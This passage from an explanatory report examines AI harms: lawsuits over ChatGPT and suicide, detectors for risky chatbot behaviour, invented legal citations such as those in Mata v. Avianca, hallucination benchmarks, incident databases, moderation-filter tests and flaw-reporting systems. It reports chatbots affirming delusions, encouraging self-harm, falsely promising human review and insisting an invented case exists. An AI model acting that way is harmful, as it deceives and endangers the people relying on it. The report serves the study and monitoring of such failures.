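Seven more plaintiffs followed Raine's parents in filing suit in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. They allege wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT drove users to suicide or harmful delusions even when those users had no earlier mental health problems. Brooks is also a plaintiff, and his case appears in a court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the joint name for the Californian suits.

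In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve product liability cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the suits arise from GPT-4o and that the court found they raise common questions of law and fact. By July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers for the plaintiffs expected 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, thought the litigation could last for years. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

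These are allegations, and OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. According to PolitiFact, the company replied that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. More generally, OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

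The courts' orders so far concern procedure. According to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself could proceed with its suit because a related state case might not settle the federal claims. Neither that ruling nor the order that joined the California cases decides whether ChatGPT caused anyone's illness or death.

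### Human review

ChatGPT falsely promised Brooks a human review. As late as August 2025, OpenAI described such reviews only for users who planned to hurt others. Software sent those conversations to a small team that could ban the account, and the company might tell the police about an imminent threat. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by November OpenAI was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and could alert parents. OpenAI has since extended alerts to adult users, who can name a trusted contact to receive them.

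NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case in which such an alert might have mattered. A mother learned only months after her daughter's death that her daughter had confided in the chatbot, in an exchange of nearly 1,800 pages. But a trusted contact helps only users who choose one beforehand.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of human reviewers that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. OpenAI's posts of August 2025 and February 2026 do not give the size of the team, the number of cases or how long decisions take, so outsiders cannot check this account.

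OpenAI also has people read ChatGPT conversations to improve its models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that the prompts they read include sensitive and personal ones. A person in distress could therefore have their messages read by someone whose job is to improve the next model, not to check on them.

### Distress among users and harm by the model

The October figures may reflect people who were already in crisis when they turned to ChatGPT, rather than distress that ChatGPT caused. OpenAI notes that mental illness exists in every society, so some users of such a widely used product will have it. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Given that range, a weekly figure of 0.07% would not be surprising even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

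The objection is correct about the prevalence figures. They count signs of crisis in users and have no comparison group, so they would be the same whether ChatGPT had caused all of these crises or none. Showing that ChatGPT does harm requires other evidence.

Some of that evidence concerns the model's replies. The transcripts show what ChatGPT contributed to Brooks's beliefs, though one case cannot show how often this happens. A study in *JAMA Psychiatry* tested ChatGPT with prompts that suggest psychosis, without involving real users. ChatGPT may accept a false premise and reinforce it (Psychiatric News, 2026). The study establishes a hazard, but it cannot show whether such replies make patients worse, because no patients took part.

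A Stanford-led team studied nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, and OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) states that the interactions "led to" severe harm, including at least one suicide. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, and "led to" is stronger than chat logs can support, because they cannot show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, reports that people who used ChatGPT for longer tended to have worse well-being, as did people who were lonelier at the start. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also use ChatGPT more.

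Dohnány et al. argue that the two explanations are compatible, since a person can be ill beforehand and the chatbot can still make the illness worse. They propose a loop in which a vulnerable user brings a belief to the chatbot, the chatbot affirms it, the user returns with a stronger version, and the user becomes more isolated from people who might disagree. The loop fits the Brooks transcripts well, but they support it with computer simulations, which show only that such a loop could work.

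It seems likely that ChatGPT made some people's crises worse, but nobody yet knows how many of the 560,000 this applies to. OpenAI's figures compare the August and October versions only by their replies. Comparing how users fared on each version would be more informative than another count of symptoms.

### Detecting risk factors in conversations

Researchers at Microsoft proposed in November 2026 to monitor something that a company can observe directly. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that software cannot detect psychological harm in a single reply, because the harm depends on the user and may take many conversations to develop. It can detect behaviour by the model that plausibly leads there. They chose eight such behaviours. In four of them the model claims to have consciousness, a human life story, a body or emotions. In the others it:

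- tells the user that it needs them to stay or come back;
- presents itself as better than human relationships;
- promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence;
- helps the user to invade another person's privacy.

To get training examples for its detectors, the team used one language model to write prompts that might provoke each behaviour, and collected 47,062 replies from several others. A model then judged nearly every reply three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority verdict became the label. Of these labels, 2.7% were positive. One human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4%.

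The best detector works in two stages. A simple statistical model, which needs little compute, first picks out replies that might contain a behaviour. A large language model then examines only those replies, and the system flags a reply if both models agree. Akpinar and colleagues compared this detector with each model alone on replies that they had set aside and a human had labelled.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Calls to the large model saved |
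|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model alone | 0.763 | 0.742 | 100% |
| Large model alone | 0.801 | 0.779 | 0% |
| Cascade | 0.860 | 0.761 | 73% |

The cascade still misses about a quarter of the cases. All of the detectors performed worst on claims of emotion, where politeness is hard to tell apart from a real claim.

The team also tried the detectors on real conversations. In 6,237 replies from a collection of delusional exchanges, the cascade flagged 14.9%. In a random sample of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large public set of ordinary conversations, it flagged 1.5%, and the first stage avoided 97.1% of the calls to the large model. The 1.5% is puzzling because the large model alone flagged only 0.4% of the WildChat replies, and by design the cascade can flag only what the large model also flags. Random variation in the large model's judgements seems unlikely to explain the gap, so the 1.5%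 needs checking before anyone treats it as a baseline.

In the delusional conversations, a behaviour flagged in one reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next. This supports the plan to add up flags over a conversation instead of reacting to each one. It does not show that one bad reply leads to another, because the behaviour may be more common in some conversations than in others. For example, if half of all conversations had a behaviour in 10% of replies and the other half never had it, the overall rate would be 5%, but the rate after a flagged reply would be 10%, even with no influence between replies.

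Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge the largest limitation: they have not linked the flags to how users fare. They also cannot estimate how many cases the detectors miss in real conversations, because nobody has labelled all the replies. They warn against using a flag to judge an individual, and recommend testing detectors on synthetic and public data so that staff don't have to routinely read private chats.

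The detectors are also limited by the choice of behaviours. They look for a promise to agree with everything, so they can miss a model that does so without promising to. None of the eight definitions covers telling Brooks that he had found a flaw in the internet and must save the world, or assuring him that someone at OpenAI would review the conversation.

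## Invented citations in court filings

In 2023 ChatGPT told a New York lawyer that a court decision it had invented was real. It later told Brooks, also falsely, that OpenAI's staff would review his conversation. False statements that a model presents as fact are usually called hallucinations. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it warned that the program sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. An invented case becomes harmful when somebody cites it in a court filing, because lawyers argue from earlier decisions and the judge relies on those decisions being real.

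### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, described what happened next in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

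Steven Schwartz, who researched and wrote the reply, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. ChatGPT answered with general statements and the conclusion he wanted, but no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and the chatbot "complied by making them up". In all the prompts that Castel quotes from this research, Schwartz took the conclusion for granted.

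Schwartz found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, the firm's research service. He also looked for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and could not find it, but he thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked for it before the first filing or before a later one.

Schwartz could not appear in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document on 1 March under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had checked the style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of them. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and the two men filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. The *Varghese* excerpt began with one man's death, moved on to a different man who had missed a flight, and carried the docket number of an unrelated case. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT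 whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases, neither of which the firm subscribed to.

The lawyers first admitted the truth on 25 May. On 22 June Castel ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to send the decision to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's March brief. The harms he listed included Avianca's wasted time and money, the court's lost time, and possible damage to the reputations of the judges named. A pre-release test could have shown that ChatGPT invents cases, but not that a lawyer would stand by a case after failing to find it.

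### Charlotin's database of cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began a public list of such cases in the spring of 2025 because he found little data on them. Willison noted that it held 116 cases from 12 countries that May. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by 23 November 2026. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

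Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026, when it contained 2,184 cases, and counted the American ones.

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| Self-represented litigants | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, with a professional sanction recorded | 116 |
| Lawyers, with the AI tool named | 117 |

The United States accounted for about 68% of the entries on the list, and 59% of the American entries involved people without a lawyer. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to October. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, but 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers. These counts are not enough to rank the tools, because four out of five lawyer entries do not identify one.

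The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that his separate list of British cases reached 100, including suspected and confirmed ones, in October. Most of this year's British cases involve people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals, according to a Guardian article that the blogger guestposter (2026) quotes in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. The same article describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, apparently from an AI answer that came up during an internet search, so lawyers can encounter invented citations without using a chatbot.

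Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes an exception for some decisions about unconfirmed allegations. The list therefore misses invented citations that nobody noticed, that no court wrote about, or that appear in decisions Charlotin has not learned of.

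In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the legal software company Clio compares some 955 American entries on the list with about 40 million American cases filed since January 2023, and arrives at a rate of one in 41,000. Clio concedes that the true number is almost certainly higher. The 40 million also include every case in which nobody used AI, so the figure doesn't show how often an AI-assisted filing contains an invented citation.

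Checking the citations themselves would give a better estimate. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were to works that do not exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Courts may catch a larger share, since each side has a motive to check the other's citations, but Charlotin's list cannot show how much larger.

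Charlotin doubts that there are many cases, all things considered. Robert reports that Charlotin's count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, but part of the fall is probably due to delays in adding cases to the list. The list grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 fourth-quarter cases by then, so at least 33 of the additions belong to earlier quarters. The errors may also be getting harder to spot. A federal appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

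### Tests of legal research tools

Most AI products for lawyers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant documents and a model writes an answer from them. In principle, this should prevent errors like Schwartz's, because the model works from real cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such products, along with GPT-4 without retrieved documents. They released a preprint in May 2024 and published the study in a journal the following year.

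The researchers put 202 questions to the tools and graded the answers by hand. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 depended on the place or date, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test so that they could not choose questions to suit the results.

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused to respond, or if the answer missed the question or was correct but cited no authority. An accurate answer was correct and properly supported. Every answer falls into one of these three groups, so some of the approximate shares below follow from the others. The last column is calculated from the rest.

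| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 18% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 25% | about 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | over 60% | about 17% | over 42% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI has a rate similar to Lexis+ AI's in the fourth column because it rarely gave a complete answer. When it did, it went wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points at a rate of 17% and 6 or 7 points at 33%, so chance does not explain the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. The rates depend on the mix of questions, and working lawyers may ask fewer that rest on a false premise.

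The vendors used the word "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, seemed to reserve the term for invented cases and statutes. The rates would be lower by that definition. In reply, Magesh and colleagues described asking Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It linked to a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, but a lawyer who trusted the answer would have been misled. Their broader definition seems more useful, since checking that a case exists does not catch this kind of error.

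In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Charlotin writes that the vendors pushed back on the study but could not dispute that their products sometimes hallucinate. He objects that the study is old and had not tested the newest models and approaches even when it came out, and he calls it "foolish and cringe" to cite it against vendors in 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, published in June 2026, still cites the study, stating in the present tense that legal research systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%.

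The evidence on current legal products is thinner. Legaltech News' *Legal AI Tools Hallucinate Less* (2026) accepts that the tools have improved but warns that the consequences can be just as severe. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. Lawyers increasingly name specific legal products when they explain their errors, according to Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase*. These explanations may be self-serving, and even if all true, they do not show how often the products fail.

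### Whether one model's error rate can stand for another's

The testing company Artificial Analysis regularly publishes error rates for general models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 short factual questions in six fields, one of which is law. The models get no documents or search tools, and the instructions tell them that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Another model grades the answers. The hallucination rate is

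wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

Artificial Analysis reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one. Its November 2026 post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

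Some results from the test's 2025 launch show that a low rate does not mean a model's answers are mostly right. The last two columns are calculated, and the final one leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
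| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's because it abstained much more often. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. A lawyer using Haiku would have received fewer false answers but would have needed to check each answer just as carefully.

The test also differs from legal work. Its questions have short, exact answers, while Schwartz asked for authorities to support a conclusion. Many lawyers now use tools that can search. The test measures a hazard, but the number of invented citations that reach a court also depends on who checks them.

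Two tests published in 2026 showed similarly wide gaps between models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave answers that matched the facts 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 59%. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist, and hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Llama did better than a Gemma model on both tests, so rankings may carry over to some extent, but the rates do not, since Llama's was about four times as high on *KGHaluBench* as on *PhantomBench*.

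The wording of a question also affects how often models hallucinate. The models in *PhantomBench* hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented thing meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Asking a chatbot whether a case it cited is real, as Schwartz did, may therefore help a little, but it doesn't replace looking the case up.

One model's error rate is thus a poor guide to another's, but developers can more safely assume that a new model will make the same kind of error. Every model named here sometimes made things up, so developers have good reason to warn of invented citations before anyone has tested a new model for them.

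### Warnings and responsibility

Developers' warnings tend to be general. OpenAI's 2022 notice covered wrong answers of every kind. The October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card gave a rate for invented answers to factual questions, but a litigant could hardly use that rate to estimate the risk of citing a fake case.

Legal vendors once made stronger claims about accuracy. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said that CoCounsel "does not make up facts". LexisNexis published a post in 2024 entitled *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*. In the LLRX article, Charlotin found that the company had since changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" and removed the opening paragraph, although the Australian version kept both. One American lawyer had quoted that paragraph to a court in defence of a filing and was fined $3,500. Most vendors now tell users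 to verify the output, which is better advice, but quietly editing a post does not inform customers who believed the earlier version.

American courts place the responsibility on whoever signs the filing. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules, a lawyer or an unrepresented party who signs a document certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, as long as the lawyer checked the result. The appeals court in the CoCounsel case warned that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". One state goes further by requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library. Clio thinks existing rules are probably enough.

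Checking citations makes sense even when a tool rarely invents them. If one citation in 100 is invented, independently of the others, a brief with 20 citations has a chance of 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of containing at least one fake. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer in the *LeTennier* case who had filed 23 fake citations argued that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court still imposed a $5,000 penalty for the fake ones. A personal warning doesn't always prevent a repeat, either. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to do it again and then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

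Whoever signs a filing is usually the last person who can stop the harm, and a lawyer can look up a case in minutes. Checking is harder for people who represent themselves. They are the largest group in the American data and Rule 11 binds them too, but many have neither legal training nor a Westlaw subscription. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) credits Shay Elbaum with a proposal to make everyone attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite. That would force some people to look for the cases, but it would not have stopped *Varghese*, which ChatGPT presented as a published case. When Judge Castel demanded a copy of it, the lawyers filed one that ChatGPT had written.

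## Public records of incidents and flaws

Damien Charlotin's list of invented citations covers one fault in one setting. Other public databases try to cover all kinds of harm from all kinds of AI system. Volunteers and editors build the best known, the AI Incident Database, mostly from news stories. These databases depend on outsiders because companies rarely report harms themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with filings that the companies involved had made to the American securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents there.

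### How a news story becomes an incident

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC published a story about a patient who had agreed to let an AI program transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The program made up a claim that she was taking illegal drugs. Five weeks later the AI Incident Database added a new entry, Incident 1695, with the story as its source. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains the steps such a story goes through.

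1. A contributor fills in a form with the story's web address, title, author, dates and full text. The contributor also marks it as an incident or an "issue", which is the database's word for a hazard that has not yet led to harm.
2. An editor checks that the story describes a specific event with harm or near harm, and that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The scribe story seems to pass easily, since a human note-taker would have had no reason to write down drug use that nobody had mentioned.
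3. The editor searches for an existing entry on the same event. If there is one, the story becomes a further report under that entry, and so does any later lawsuit or official response. If there is none, the editor creates an incident, with a neutral description of about 500 characters and the names of the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved.
4. Researchers may later classify the incident. One scheme, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harms such as injury from intangible ones. Another records the likely technical cause and notes whether it is known or only possible.

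Incidents are often recorded without being analyzed. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had labels from the harm scheme and 188 from the cause scheme, so about three-quarters had no structured analysis of what went wrong.

Editors record allegations that somebody has documented in public, but they do not investigate the events, which is why the title of Incident 1695 includes the word "reportedly". They count a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot is a near miss, but a robot detecting the fault and shutting itself down usually is not. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error. By this rule, a fake case that a lawyer discovers before filing is not an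 incident, although the model behaved as it did for Steven Schwartz.

### Why more entries do not mean more harm

The database has roughly doubled in two years. It held a little over 750 incidents in September 2024, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) later counted 1,460. By 21 September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1,697, but the actual total may be slightly lower because editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

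Mengesha and colleagues point out that such a count mixes together how much people use AI, how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to be recorded. In simplified form,

entries = use × harm per use × share of harms recorded.

If AI use doubles, harm per use falls by a third, and the share of harms recorded rises by half, the number of entries doubles (2 × 2/3 × 3/2 = 2), even though each use has become safer on average.

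The share of harms recorded in a database can change a great deal without anybody noticing. According to Mengesha and colleagues, someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record, and pass it to somebody who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. As a hypothetical example, if half of all harms pass each of these six steps, 1.6% reach the database. If 60% pass each step, 4.7% do, and the number of entries almost triples with no change in harm. Some harms are also more likely than others to be recorded. A shocking reply from an American chatbot is likely to reach the database, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is unlikely to.

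Contributors' habits also affect what the database records. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named people, and most of those who described their methods submitted articles they happened to read. Some articles are already old when they are submitted. Of the five entries on the database's home page on 21 September 2026, one concerned a police officer's arrest in October 2022 and another a knife attack in October 2024. Counting incidents by date of entry would assign both to 2026.

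The AI Incident Database also misses many harms. Charlotin's list, which covers only court cases, has more entries than the database has for all harms in all settings.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated record, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so when reporters return to an event a week later, their articles can become a second incident. It also picks up general articles about trends. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's records for actual harm and merged duplicates, including those that matched other databases. This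 left 6,129 incidents, even though they collected the data later, in September 2026.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from use for one subject, American conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The shares in the last row are calculated from the two rows above it.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
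| Individual cases among those OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Entries rose sixfold in one database and almost tenfold in the other, while the estimated number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds and their share nearly halved. The direction is plausible, but the totals are unreliable because they depend on OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users holding for every chatbot in both years. They also depend on rates of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, which OpenAI said do not represent ordinary traffic, so the true number is probably lower. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, they found only a 58.6% chance that use had grown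 while harm per conversation had not.

### How often an entry identifies the model

There seems to be no published count of how many entries identify both the model and its version, but the share is probably small. Editors of the AI Incident Database enter the product or model "when known", and Atherton and McGregor list no field for the version. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of car accidents often lack the technical details needed to tell one fault from another. In Charlotin's list, most American entries involving lawyers do not name the tool.

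A product name in an incident entry is of limited use without a version. The entry on the knife attack names ChatGPT, but OpenAI has repeatedly changed the model behind ChatGPT. If an entry said only that ChatGPT had encouraged someone to stop taking medication in April 2025, readers could not tell whether the flattering version was responsible or which document should describe the fault.

Better forms would only partly fix the lack of version information, because reporters and victims usually do not know which version was involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, while developers and deployers can collect full data on their own systems. The European Commission asks companies for software versions on its form for mandatory reports, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

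### RealHarm and the filters

Testing a safeguard against a past incident requires the conversation itself, which a short description of the incident does not provide. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources for such conversations. It kept the 68 cases that met three conditions: the incident involved a language model application that exchanges text with a user, credible evidence preserved all or much of the exact conversation, and the failure could harm the deployer.

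Misinformation was the most common hazard, at more than a third of the cases. Replies that didn't follow the conversation and cases in which a user got the application to break its own rules each made up about 10%. The main damage to the deployer was reputational in 87% of cases, legal in just over 10%, and financial in only two cases. One of those two was a factual error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. Deployers left the application unchanged in 69% of cases, patched it in 19%, and shut it down in 12%.

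The figure for reputation is largely a result of how the cases were selected, because only public cases were included and bad publicity damages reputations. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this bias and warn against using such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. They also counted only damage to deployers, so a conversation that badly hurt a user but only slightly embarrassed the company would rank as minor.

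They then tested how many of the 68 failures existing filters would have caught. They replayed the conversations through ten moderation systems (programs that flag unacceptable text) and three general language models instructed to act as moderators. To measure false alarms, they rewrote each conversation so that the application behaved properly. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Failures flagged, of 68 | Safe versions flagged, of 68 |
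|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| LangchainEval | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the counts. Le Jeune and colleagues report different false-alarm rates, such as 40% for LLM Guard, because they divided false alarms by all the flags a system raised rather than by the 68 safe conversations.

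No dedicated filter caught most of the failures while allowing nearly all the safe conversations. LLM Guard caught the most failures, but it would also have blocked half of the safe conversations. Filters built to detect abuse also cannot detect that a polite, confident statement is false, and false statements were the largest group of failures.

The test made the filters look better than they would in real use. For systems that judge messages one at a time, the researchers counted a flag on the user's message as a catch in the original conversation, but they checked only the application's replies in the safe version. A filter that flagged a user's harmless question could therefore be credited with a catch without a false alarm being counted against it. GPT-4o had different advantages, because it used a list of hazards that the researchers had drawn up from these same cases and had written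 the first drafts of the safe versions. GPT-4o's lead over the filters is large enough that some of it is probably real, but 90% is too much to expect on new failures.

### Flaw reports from outside researchers

An incident database can record a harm only after it has happened and somebody has written about it. Outside researchers sometimes find a fault earlier and then need to reach the people who can fix it. Participants at a 2024 workshop called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other researchers developed these ideas in a 2025 paper and then built a reporting system.

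*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the survey behind it. It defines a flaw as a condition or behaviour that allows an AI system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not it has harmed anyone. It compares 12 existing reporting forms, which had 7 to 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (such as through a website or another company's product) and the user's location. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

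A person who reports a flaw through FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the system directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

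FLARE-AI turns the reporter's answers into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the model the reporter names. The reporter chooses which of them to send it to, and FLARE-AI does not keep a copy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement, in which a developer such as Meta would subscribe to a tag like "Llama 3.3" and receive every report that carries it.

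Routing matters because one flaw can affect many models, and there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher might spend a day or more filling in forms to warn a dozen organisations. But a tag can reach only the developers whose models somebody has connected with the flaw. A person who finds a fault in one chatbot may not know which other products share it, particularly if a deployer has built a derived model under a new name. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through further training.

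When the team released the system on 1 July 2026, it was a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It now connects to a platform at Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled faults in ordinary software. Staff there can review a report, check whether other vendors have the same weakness, and issue a public identifier for it. This could make up for what an individual reporter does not know. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Even a good form cannot ensure that a company reads the reports it receives. Allan Brooks, for example, contacted OpenAI's support team three times and got no useful answer.

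Researchers who probe an AI system for flaws may break its terms of service, and some fear lawsuits. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security faults, introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that organisations adopting it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action against it, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers if third parties bring claims against them. The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls, so a researcher testing whether a flaw affects five developers' models would need all five to adopt it or a similar promise to be protected throughout.

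### What developers publish about use

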